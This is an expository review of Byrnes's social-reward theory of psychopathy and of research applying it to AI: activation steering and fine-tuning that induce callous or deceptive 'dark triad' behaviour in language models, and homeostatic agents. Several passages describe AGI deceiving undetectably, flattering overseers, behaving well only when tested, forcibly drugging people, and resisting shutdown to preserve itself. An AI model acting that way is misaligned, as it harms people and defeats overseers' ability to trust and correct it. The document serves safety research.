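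Byrnes proposes that the brain reads other people's feelings with a predictor trained on its own body. People sense the state of their bodies, and from this the brain learns concepts such as stress. The predictor then learns that the concept of stress goes with real stress in the body. Suppose a woman sees that her colleague Zoe is tense. The person signal turns the woman's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feeling no longer have to match her own state, so they shift to match Zoe's. The predictor responds to Zoe's stress as it would to the woman's own. Because the person signal is on, the fixed circuit treats this response as information about someone else.

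Learning has to pause during that moment. Otherwise the predictor would learn that Zoe's stress often comes without stress in the woman's own body, and would stop responding to Zoe. Byrnes also distinguishes this reading from a learned reaction to Zoe. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, another predictor will learn that meetings with her are stressful, and the woman will feel tense even when Zoe is in an excellent mood.

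The method works only for feelings. A fixed circuit can use a signal for pain or stress, but not the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Byrnes therefore expects no social instinct to respond directly to what other people see or think. So a fault in his circuit would not directly explain why psychopathic prisoners did not automatically take the avatar's point of view in the dot task. It might explain this indirectly, if people who get little reward from others' feelings also get less practice at thinking about others.

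The friend-or-enemy setting determines whether another person's pain feels bad or good. Byrnes guesses that it moves towards "friend" when someone brings good things, such as food, and that many other things affect it too. The setting may be controlled by two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as there are for hunger and fullness.

Arousal then scales the result. Someone may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react far more strongly to the boss's displeasure, because more is at stake. Byrnes links this arousal to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. The pupils follow these changes over about a second, and sweating is slower. Much of the evidence on psychopathy comes from sweating, which measures the brief arousal in Byrnes's circuit only roughly.

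### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

The circuit would produce two motives, depending on what the other person is thinking about. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone or says "hey" to them, the person signal fires strongly while Zoe is thinking about them. If they get a reward from Zoe's pleasure at such moments, they will learn to want her to like them, as well as to want her to be happy. Byrnes earlier treated the wish to feel liked as a separate innate drive, but now thinks it needs no extra circuit.

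*Social drives 1*, which Byrnes published in 2025, divides the rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

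People can get these rewards just by thinking. Byrnes argues that the thought of a spider produces a real punishment signal of its own. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, people would soon learn to solve the problem by shutting their eyes. The same should apply to the thought of a friend's suffering. This improves on Blair's violence inhibition mechanism, which had trouble explaining why an official would mind hurting people he never sees.

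People can also feel approval just by imagining it. A man who returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching may briefly imagine how his friends would see him, and feel proud. Byrnes suspects that many people do something like this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that it explains much of why they follow rules in private. Lykken had a similar motive in mind when he suggested that affectionate parents could raise a fearless child to behave well out of pride.

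Byrnes thinks sympathy and the desire for approval vary somewhat independently between people, even though he proposes that one circuit produces both rewards. For example, Phoebe hardly reacts to a stranger's voice across the street but does react when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is active mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval more than she learns sympathy. In a footnote, Byrnes predicts that people with low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but calls the prediction unchecked and fairly weak.

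In the survey by Foulkes and colleagues, people with stronger psychopathic traits enjoyed kindness less than others did but enjoyed admiration about as much. This result fits the prediction quite well if psychopathic traits are associated with low arousal.

### How sure Byrnes is

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes treats the innate detectors and the learning process that extends them as well established. Byrnes feels "pretty good" about a newer idea, the reading of other people's feelings, but considers the circuit that turns this reading into reward much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". A preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still offers only a sketch of an answer.

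Nobody has found the cells for the person signal or for the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes suggests tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its signals and testing each destination. Some supporting evidence comes from rats, which free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it. But Byrnes points out that a rat might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without reading that rat's feelings.

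Byrnes has also revised the theory to fit everyday experience. He previously proposed that people want approval from those they admire. He now proposes that they want it from those who seem important to them, such as a boss they only mildly like. This may well be an improvement, but because he revised the theory to fit these common observations, they give it little extra support.

### Low arousal as the cause of psychopathy

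Byrnes proposes that the root cause of psychopathy is chronically low arousal. Because momentary arousal multiplies the output of the social circuit, both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are very weak. Hunger and most other drives do not pass through the circuit, so they keep their normal strength. The result would be someone with ordinary appetites who cares very little about how other people feel or what other people think of them. Byrnes usually calls such people "sociopaths", but not in Lykken's special sense of the word.

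On this account, psychopathy results from arousal that is set too low rather than from a broken part of the circuit. This reinterprets some of the evidence for low fear. Weak sweating before a shock would still be a sign of the problem, but psychopaths would be callous because their arousal is too low to make other people's feelings matter, not because punishment failed to teach them. That could explain why weak reactions to threat are associated with Factor 1 and not with Factor 2. Schachter and Latané's finding that adrenaline helped psychopathic prisoners avoid shocks also suggests that arousal is set too low.

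The argument has a gap, however, because a person's general level of arousal is different from the brief jump on recognising someone, and only the jump enters the circuit. A shout can still startle a sleepy person. Byrnes's argument works only if people with chronically low arousal also have smaller jumps, and the evidence for that is mixed. Burley and colleagues found no link between psychopathy and pupil responses to unpleasant pictures. Psychopathic offenders' hearts also sped up as much as other people's before a punishment.

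In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests as a more elegant possibility that arousal strengthens every good or bad feeling, not only social ones. If so, people with low arousal should also care less about food, money and pain, and their selfish motives would have no advantage over their social ones. His explanation of psychopathy works only if this strengthening is mostly confined to the social circuit.

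Byrnes does not apply the account to everyone diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. He thinks a second group has something closer to an anger disorder. In terms of the circuit, these people might treat others as enemies too readily, which would make them resemble the hostile, anxious prisoners whom researchers class as secondary psychopaths.

Very strong sympathy could also lead to callous behaviour, because a person who finds others' distress unbearable may shut it out instead of helping. Byrnes compares this to someone who will pick up a single piece of litter to make a park pleasanter, but will walk away from a whole skip's worth. The idea fits Kimonis's proposal that some callous children began as unusually sensitive ones, and it means that strengthening a social drive does not always make someone kinder.

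Byrnes attributes impulsivity to low arousal too, because people with low arousal get bored and look for thrills. He therefore thinks we can't generalize from the laziness and recklessness of sociopaths to all minds without social motives. This is disturbing for brain-like AGI because, while many human psychopaths reveal themselves by making a mess of their lives, a machine could lack sympathy and still be patient, careful and hard-working.

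Weak Approval Reward would also explain playing for pity, which the psychologist Martha Stout regards as typical of sociopaths. Most people want to be admired, so they dislike being pitied. Someone who doesn't care about admiration can appeal to pity whenever it is useful. A psychopath may still seek power, however, because of a separate drive to feel feared. Byrnes suspects that people have this drive, and it could be strong in some psychopaths and weak in others.

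Another writer on the forum where Byrnes publishes has suggested that psychopathy comes from a weak fear of losing status. The writer treats seeking status and fearing its loss as separate drives, mainly because they feel different, and calls the scheme a "fake framework". A weak fear of losing status could explain why people with psychopathic traits enjoy admiration but are not easily shamed. It explains callousness less well, since a person without that fear could still feel sorry for someone who is hurt.

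### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the theories differ. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and Byrnes does not give an equation like this one:

reward = attention × friend setting × arousal × perceived feeling.

Attention is 1 if one is thinking of the person as a person and 0 if not. The friend setting runs from −1 for a hated enemy to 1 for a close friend, arousal from 0 to 1, and the perceived feeling from −1 for agony to 1 for joy. For a typical man whose friend is in pain, the reward might be

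1 × 0.8 × 1 × (−0.9) = −0.72.

The negative number is a punishment, which gives him a reason to help. Each theory changes something different:

| Theory | What changes | Reward when the friend is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Low arousal (Byrnes) | Arousal falls to 0.1 | −0.072 |
| Attention theory (Newman) | Attention is 1 on only one occasion in ten | −0.72 on that occasion and 0 on the others |
| VIM (Blair) | The circuit gets no reading of distress | 0 |
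| Hostility | The friend setting becomes −0.8 | +0.72 |
| Low fear (Lykken) | Nothing in the circuit | −0.72 |
| Excessive approach | Nothing in the circuit, but gains count double | −0.72, which a gain can outweigh |
| Slow learning (IES) | The learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02 | −0.72, with little lasting effect |

Low arousal and poor attention give the same average of −0.072, so a programmer who looked only at an AGI's average response to suffering couldn't tell which fault it had. Prompting the AGI to attend to the suffering would distinguish them, because the response would jump to −0.72 if the fault were poor attention but stay at −0.072 if it were low arousal. Psychopathic offenders have shown both patterns. Those in Meffert's study responded almost normally when she asked them to empathise, but those in Decety's did not respond normally even when he asked them to imagine another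 person in pain.

To avoid the attention deficit, the programmers would have to make sure that the system thinks about people without being told to. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests making it somewhat rewarding for an AGI to pay attention to people at all. A fair test would be to give the system an absorbing task, let someone nearby get hurt, and record the reward signal without mentioning the person. Asking "how does she feel?" would spoil the test by directing the system's attention to her.

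Low arousal calls for a different precaution. In people, arousal tracks how much an interaction matters to oneself, so an AGI with a direct copy of the circuit would care most about whoever could most affect it. As the AGI grew more powerful, fewer people could affect it, and its sympathy might shrink even if nobody changed its reward function. The programmers could prevent this by keeping the arousal multiplier constant instead of letting it depend on the stakes. They would need to compare the system's responses to its owner and to a stranger with no influence over it, and repeat the comparison as it became more capable.

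If the reading of distress is missing, more attention and more arousal make no difference, because they only multiply that reading. Byrnes considers several ways to provide it. An AGI could have humanlike emotions of its own and use them to read other people's, as the brain does in the 2024 proposal. It could also watch a great many videos of people, and programmers could then find and label the learned concepts that correspond to emotions. Byrnes leans towards the second method but notes that nobody has a complete account of human emotions to guide the labelling.

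To test how the AGI reads emotions, the programmers would have to examine the signal itself, because a system can name an emotion correctly without being affected by it. The tests should include people who hide their pain and people who only pretend to suffer. The programmers would also have to check whose welfare the AGI responds to. Byrnes worries about an AGI that ignores some humans, and about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

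The enemy setting is the most dangerous fault in the table. Indifference gives the system no reason to hurt anyone, but at +0.72 the person's pain would reward it. The programmers could fix the setting so that it is always positive, and Byrnes thinks that spite can and should be left out of an AGI. But if the system uses its own emotions to read other people's, it may be unable to recognise spite without having some. Byrnes's fallback is to include a very little spite, perhaps only during training. The programmers should test the system with people who insult it, obstruct it and try to switch it off, since a change of sign would never show up in a friendly conversation.

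Low fear doesn't change the value of the friend's pain, which stays at −0.72, so a fearless person can still be kind. A system with a strong fear of punishment and no sympathy is more worrying for a designer, because it would behave well in every test it knew about. To detect this, the designer could compare how it behaves when it expects a penalty with how it behaves when it is sure that none will follow.

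With excessive approach, the punishment is also intact, but an exaggerated reward outweighs it. Suppose the man could gain 0.5 by hurting his friend. The total would normally be 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, so he would refrain. If gains count double, the total becomes 1 − 0.72 = +0.28, and he goes ahead. To prevent this, programmers would have to cap the total from any other reward or make some harms impossible to outweigh. They would also have to test the system with very large gains.

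Slow learning is the hardest fault to notice at the time. The standard learning rule described earlier moves a learned value part of the way towards each new result. If hurting the friend brings −0.72 every time, its learned value after n episodes is

V = −0.72 × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ),

where α is the learning rate. After ten episodes, a man with a rate of 0.2 has a learned value of −0.64, close to the full −0.72. With a rate of 0.02 he has reached only −0.13, and he would need about 110 episodes to catch up. He minds each time but goes on to do it again. The programmers would therefore have to check what the system does next, in a new situation where the victim is absent and the only thing to hold it back is what it has learned.

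Ordinary people also switch parts of the circuit off. *Social drives 1* lists five ways to feel less sympathy, or none, for someone who is suffering: not thinking about them, not seeing them as a person, seeing them as an enemy, seeing them as unimportant, and believing they are fine. Each corresponds to a term in the equation. Because the punishment is unpleasant, people have a motive to do any of these instead of helping. In the example, helping the friend or forgetting him would each raise the reward from −0.72 to about 0, but deciding he is an enemy would raise it to +0.72.

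Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever resist this temptation. Approval Reward may be part of the explanation, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. Anxiety can also force attention back to a problem, and people seem to have a general drive to think about one another. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would have none of these protections, so it might learn to be callous even if every part of its circuit worked when the programmers first tested it.

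### Why sympathy alone would not be enough

An AGI whose Sympathy Reward never failed could still be a disaster. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a system that plans ahead to achieve its goals will by default use any means that work. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) If its goal is for people to be happy, it could forcibly drug them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes extreme cases in which the system straps everyone to tables and puts them on heroin drips, or kills everyone and fills the universe with whatever material feels the most pleasure.

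People have sympathy too, and they feel a little of the same temptation. Byrnes thinks sympathy gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and that it played a part in the history of lobotomy. Approval Reward usually stops people from acting this way by making them want the friend to approve of what they are doing, and want to be the kind of person who respects other people's wishes.

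Fear of punishment would not restrain a powerful AGI in the same way. If a planner learns that lying is bad because it leads to punishment, it has learned that getting caught is bad. Byrnes gives a similar example in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules. The difference between following the rules and being seen to follow them hardly matters while the robot is weak. But a superintelligence could find lies nobody would ever detect, and it could wait until it had a plan nobody could stop. Lykken's theory would be a poor guide for designing such a system even if it were correct about psychopaths.

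Approval Reward might have the same weakness. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people are often honest because they imagine the shame of getting caught, that unchecked power tends to corrupt them, and that an AGI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people take pride in qualities that bring them no advantage. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme difference in power, but only if the system acquires them in the right way.

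One wrong way is to reward the AGI whenever a particular person approves of it. Byrnes expects such a system to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how it comes across. It would then flatter people and, if necessary, deceive them. Byrnes prefers to start from a motive unrelated to approval. An AGI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. Byrnes admits that this scheme looks convoluted and may appeal partly because Byrnes has a similar temperament. Byrnes likes the overall plan built on it best but still expects that plan to fail.

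It is also unclear how strong each reward should be. If Sympathy Reward is too strong, the system pursues pleasure above all else, while a Sympathy Reward that is too weak has no effect. Byrnes's optimist infers that some strength in between must work. The pessimist suspects that the AGI's wish to make people happy would win in the end, with the AGI gradually changing what people approve of until they no longer objected to the heroin drips. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since an AGI that took pride in respecting people's wishes might notice what it was doing and stop. But he does not yet know how to find the right balance.

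## Attempts to apply psychopathy research to AI systems

Byrnes's circuit is a design for a machine that nobody has built. Other researchers have drawn more general lessons for AI from psychopathy or tried to produce psychopathic traits in existing systems.

### A step the system cannot skip

Cameron Berg, an AI safety researcher, made one such proposal in *Computational signatures of psychopathy*, a December 2022 essay. Berg attributes Factor 1 and Factor 2 to different deficits rather than to a single core deficit. Factor 1 is explained mainly by a failure to take another's point of view automatically, which psychopathic prisoners showed with the avatar in the dot task, and Factor 2 mainly by poor learning from losses, which they showed in Blair's number game.

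Berg thinks that psychopathic people can choose whether to consider how their actions affect others, whereas most people can't help doing so. The essay therefore recommends that an AI agent predict how each possible act would affect people before it chooses one, with no way to skip this step.

The recommendation requires the agent to predict how its actions will make people feel, but doesn't specify how much weight the agent should give that prediction. Suppose an agent that manages a shop can save money by cancelling a night shift at the last minute. If it gives the staff's feelings no weight, it will cancel even if it correctly predicts their distress every time. Berg assumes that the system will treat making someone sad as bad, but the required prediction doesn't guarantee this.

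Berg also recommends that AI systems learn from punishment as well as reward. Berg notes that societies teach most of their rules through punishment. For example, they jail robbers rather than give tax breaks to people who don't rob. Berg suspects that brains use largely separate machinery for pursuing good things and avoiding bad ones, and expects a similar split in future AI systems that learn many goals over a long period. Designers might neglect avoidance because it is easier to specify what a system should do than what it shouldn't, or because punishing a possibly conscious machine seems cruel.

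In most current AI systems, a punishment is only a low number on the same scale as the rewards. If a programmer adds 10 to every reward in a task that never ends, a punishment of −5 becomes a reward of +5, but the best behaviour stays the same. Such a system can't lose its ability to learn from punishment while still learning normally from reward, unless its designers make it treat the two differently, for example by giving it a lower learning rate for results that are worse than expected.

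### Byrnes's reply

In a reply to the essay, Byrnes objected to the words "deficit" and "impaired". Someone can dislike scary films without anything being broken. Psychopathic people may similarly have some unusual settings, so that a thought most people find very unpleasant bothers them only slightly. Too little practice at considering other minds could then explain the dot task results without any loss of ability. Byrnes offered this as a possibility, without confidence.

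Byrnes also doubted that the players in the number game cared only about points, since some may have enjoyed pressing the button to see what would happen. That enjoyment wouldn't explain why the size of the losses hardly mattered to them, but low sensitivity to losses would. Still, Pauli and colleagues later found that young people with conduct disorder were more inclined to act regardless of the outcome, which is roughly the tendency Byrnes had in mind.

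Byrnes disagrees with Berg most about punishment by other people. Parents constantly praise and scold their children, yet in twin and adoption studies, growing up in the same home barely affects adult behaviour. Byrnes therefore predicts that a psychopathic child raised entirely through rewards would still become a psychopathic adult. This prediction also contradicts Lykken, who thought affectionate parents could raise a fearless child well. But twin and adoption studies mostly compare ordinary homes, so they can't rule out that a very unusual upbringing would help.

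The two theories imply different designs. If psychopathic people lack the ability to predict others' feelings, the AI needs a better predictor, and the designer should test its accuracy. If they instead find other people's welfare too weakly rewarding, the designer must also make that welfare more rewarding to the system. The system would then learn to predict people's welfare without a rule requiring it, because the predictions would help it get the reward. To test for this motive, the designer could train a system with Berg's compulsory step and then remove the step. If the system stopped considering people, it had been following the rule without acquiring the motive.

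### Turning up dark traits in a language model

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) studied the Dark Triad in an existing language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). Berg and Lulla assume that people with these traits understand others' feelings but do not share them, which is close to Blair's view. They asked whether the model would show the same combination, and whether it would show some antisocial tendencies without others.

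A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, while it works out the next word. Researchers can train a second network to describe each list as a mixture of a few "features", each of which tends to be active for one kind of content, such as threats. In feature steering, they add more of a chosen feature while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature.

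This doesn't change what the model has learned, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the feature.

To find suitable features, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They chose three features that were much more active in the manipulative role, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They compared these with three features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". In another condition, they told the model to be deeply Machiavellian instead of steering it.

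The model then completed two questionnaires, one on dark traits and one on empathy. It also responded to 12 short scenarios written for the study, 20 moral dilemmas, and a game in which it could mislead another player. Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times. The scores in the table run from 1 to 5, except for the percentages.

| Measure | No steering | Features from role-play | Features from labels | Told to be Machiavellian |
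|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices in the scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Dark traits | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Approval of harm that does little good | 20% | 48% | 46% | 40% |

With the role-play features, the model became much more likely to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work. Its callousness score roughly doubled, while its score for cognitive empathy (understanding other people's feelings) fell only slightly. This resembles the combination psychologists describe in people. But the empathy scores come from a questionnaire, so they measure the model's self-reported ability to read feelings, not its actual ability.

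The features found from labels raised the dark-trait score but did not change the choices in the scenarios, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on an AI system's description of itself. In the dilemmas, however, these features raised approval of harm almost as much as the others did. Approval also rose, to 40 per cent, when Berg and Lulla turned down the role-play features, a change that should have made the model kinder. The dilemmas may therefore partly measure how much steering disrupts the model's usual answers.

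### Why an effect of 10.62 is not enormous

Berg and Lulla report that steering with the role-play features changed the scenario choices by a Cohen's d of 10.62, many times larger than any effect in the psychopathy research described so far. The standard deviation used to calculate d usually measures variation between individuals in research on people, but here it measured variation between five runs of one model answering the same questions.

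Suppose a man weighs himself five times, then five more times wearing a one-kilogram coat. If his scale's readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms, the coat has an effect of d = 10. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kilograms, the same coat adds only 0.07 standard deviations relative to the variation between people.

The model's score rose by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.07. If people's scores on these scenarios had a standard deviation of, say, 0.6, the same rise would give a d of about 1.3, which is still large but not extraordinary. Making the model's answers less random could also increase d without making the model more callous. Berg and Lulla chose the steering strength partly by trying several settings on the same scenarios, which may have exaggerated the rise slightly.

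### Did exploitation really separate from deception?

Steering did not make the model more deceptive, which is Berg and Lulla's most surprising result. In one scenario the model could let a colleague take the blame for something, and in another it could hide a defect from a car buyer. It gave the least deceptive answer to both, with or without steering. Steering did not change its answers in the deception game either. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected the model more thoroughly against lying than against exploiting people.

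The game is weak evidence for this. The model was given the amounts that two options would pay each player, and it recommended one option to a player who trusted it. Its recommendations did not change when Berg and Lulla told it to be Machiavellian, and it still recommended option B when they swapped the two options' payoffs. It therefore seems to have recommended B out of habit, without deciding whether to lie for gain.

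The boundary between exploitation and deception is also unclear. Under steering, the model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited, which the study counts as exploitation. It also began to approve of hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The two unchanged scenarios suggest that some kinds of deception were harder to induce, but not that deception in general was unaffected.

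The evidence that the harmful tendencies differ from one another is somewhat better. Adding only the "acting without consequences" feature made the model more inclined to retaliate against an insult and to ignore bullying. Adding only the "manipulation and control" feature encouraged exploitation, but not retaliation or ignoring bullying. The three features together produced a rise of 0.77 points, less than the 0.85-point sum of their separate rises, although Berg and Lulla say that the combined effect was greater than the sum.

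Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that lying did increase when they changed models by another method. They gave seven older models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including the same Llama model, extra training on answers to personality questionnaires. One set contained answers like those a highly psychopathic person would give. Given three chances to gain by lying, the models lied an average of 1.03 times before this training and 1.53 times after training on the psychopathic answers. The apparent separation between exploitation and deception may therefore depend on the model, the test or how the model is changed.

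The training did not isolate psychopathy, and the models seem to have learned a general villainous character more than a specific disorder. Models trained on psychopathic answers scored 3.58 out of 5 on a separate psychopathy scale, lower than the 3.86 scored by those trained on Machiavellian answers. For OpenAI's models, Lulla and colleagues also had to leave out 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements that broke the company's rules.

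A language model learns to portray a callous character from human writing, which includes crime novels and psychologists' descriptions of people who understand feelings without sharing them. A steered model that seems callous but perceptive may be reproducing those descriptions, so its resemblance to psychopathic people is not independent evidence that they are correct. The model also has no innate drives that could have been weak while it was learning. Experiments on such models can test whether traits separate in a model's behaviour, but not which missing drive makes a person, or would make a brain-like AGI, callous. To test that, researchers would need to train systems with different reward functions and see which become callous.

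### Giving a machine something to lose

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, of the University of Southern California, wants to give AI a sense of its own vulnerability. Margaret Crable explains the reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a university article from January 2026. Human sociopaths feel little concern for others but at least fear for themselves, whereas an AI system has nothing to fear. Damasio would give it internal variables that represent its health. Good actions would keep these variables steady, while bad actions would disrupt them.

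Damasio's proposal partly resembles Lykken's theory, because the system would behave well to avoid being hurt. But Damasio also wants it to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which is closer to Blair's aversion to distress. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Damasio, argue that machines that only recognise feelings will tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing this requires vulnerability and full empathy.

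The idea goes back to *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), which proposes machines with self-preservation as a basic goal. The proposal is theoretical, but two later studies tested parts of it.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built an image classifier that could damage its own ability to learn. It identified handwritten digits and chose whether to "ingest" each one. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. When the researchers swapped the digits' labels very rapidly, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable classifier continued to improve. The vulnerable classifier did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the labels stayed the same. The experiment tested adaptability rather than empathy,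 because there was nobody else for the classifier to help or harm.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether vulnerable agents would help each other. In their simplest simulation, only one of two agents had food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step unless the agent ate. At every step, the agent with food could eat or pass food to its partner. The agent's need, called its drive, was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. It earned reward by reducing

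total drive = own drive + w × partner's drive.

In some versions w was 0, so only the agent's own energy counted, and in others w was 0.5. Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. With w at 0, passing food gains the agent nothing and loses it about 0.29 on average, because it might run low itself. With w at 0.5, helping the partner is worth about 1.47, so passing food yields a net gain of about 1.18 on that step.

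Agents with w at 0 rarely shared, even when they could observe their partner's exact energy level. Agents with w at 0.5 shared regularly, and those that could also observe their partner's energy were better at passing food when the partner needed it. The same difference between caring and merely observing appeared in two larger simulations where the agents could move around.

This bears directly on Berg's proposal. Observing their partner's need was not enough to make the agents help, even though they received that information at every step and could not skip it. Vulnerability was not enough either, because all the agents were vulnerable and they helped only when their partner's need counted in the reward.

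The programmers had built the partner's need into the reward themselves, which makes the result less impressive. They had also made selfishness unusually safe. The simulation ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps, but the selfish agent received no penalty when that happened. With a penalty, it might have learned to share purely to avoid it.

Yoshida and Man also made the task harder by hiding the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers computed from its energy. The agent with food learned what its own expressions meant, then used that to read its partner's. This resembles Byrnes's suggestion that people read others' feelings with a predictor trained on their own bodies. Agents that shared the partner's need kept both agents alive much longer if they had trained this skill.

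The method worked because both agents produced expressions exactly the same way. An AGI with variables for battery charge and damaged parts would not learn from those variables what a person's frown means. The simulated agents also could not make a hungry partner look well fed without feeding it. A more capable system might find it easier to change the partner's expression than to feed it.

A system that protects its own health may also resist shutdown. Man and colleagues raised this danger of self-preserving robots and discuss giving the robots empathy as a solution. But a programmer could remove the agent's own drive from the formula and keep the partner's, and the agent would still have a reason to share. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent, so their experiment does not show that a machine must be able to suffer harm before it can care about anyone else.
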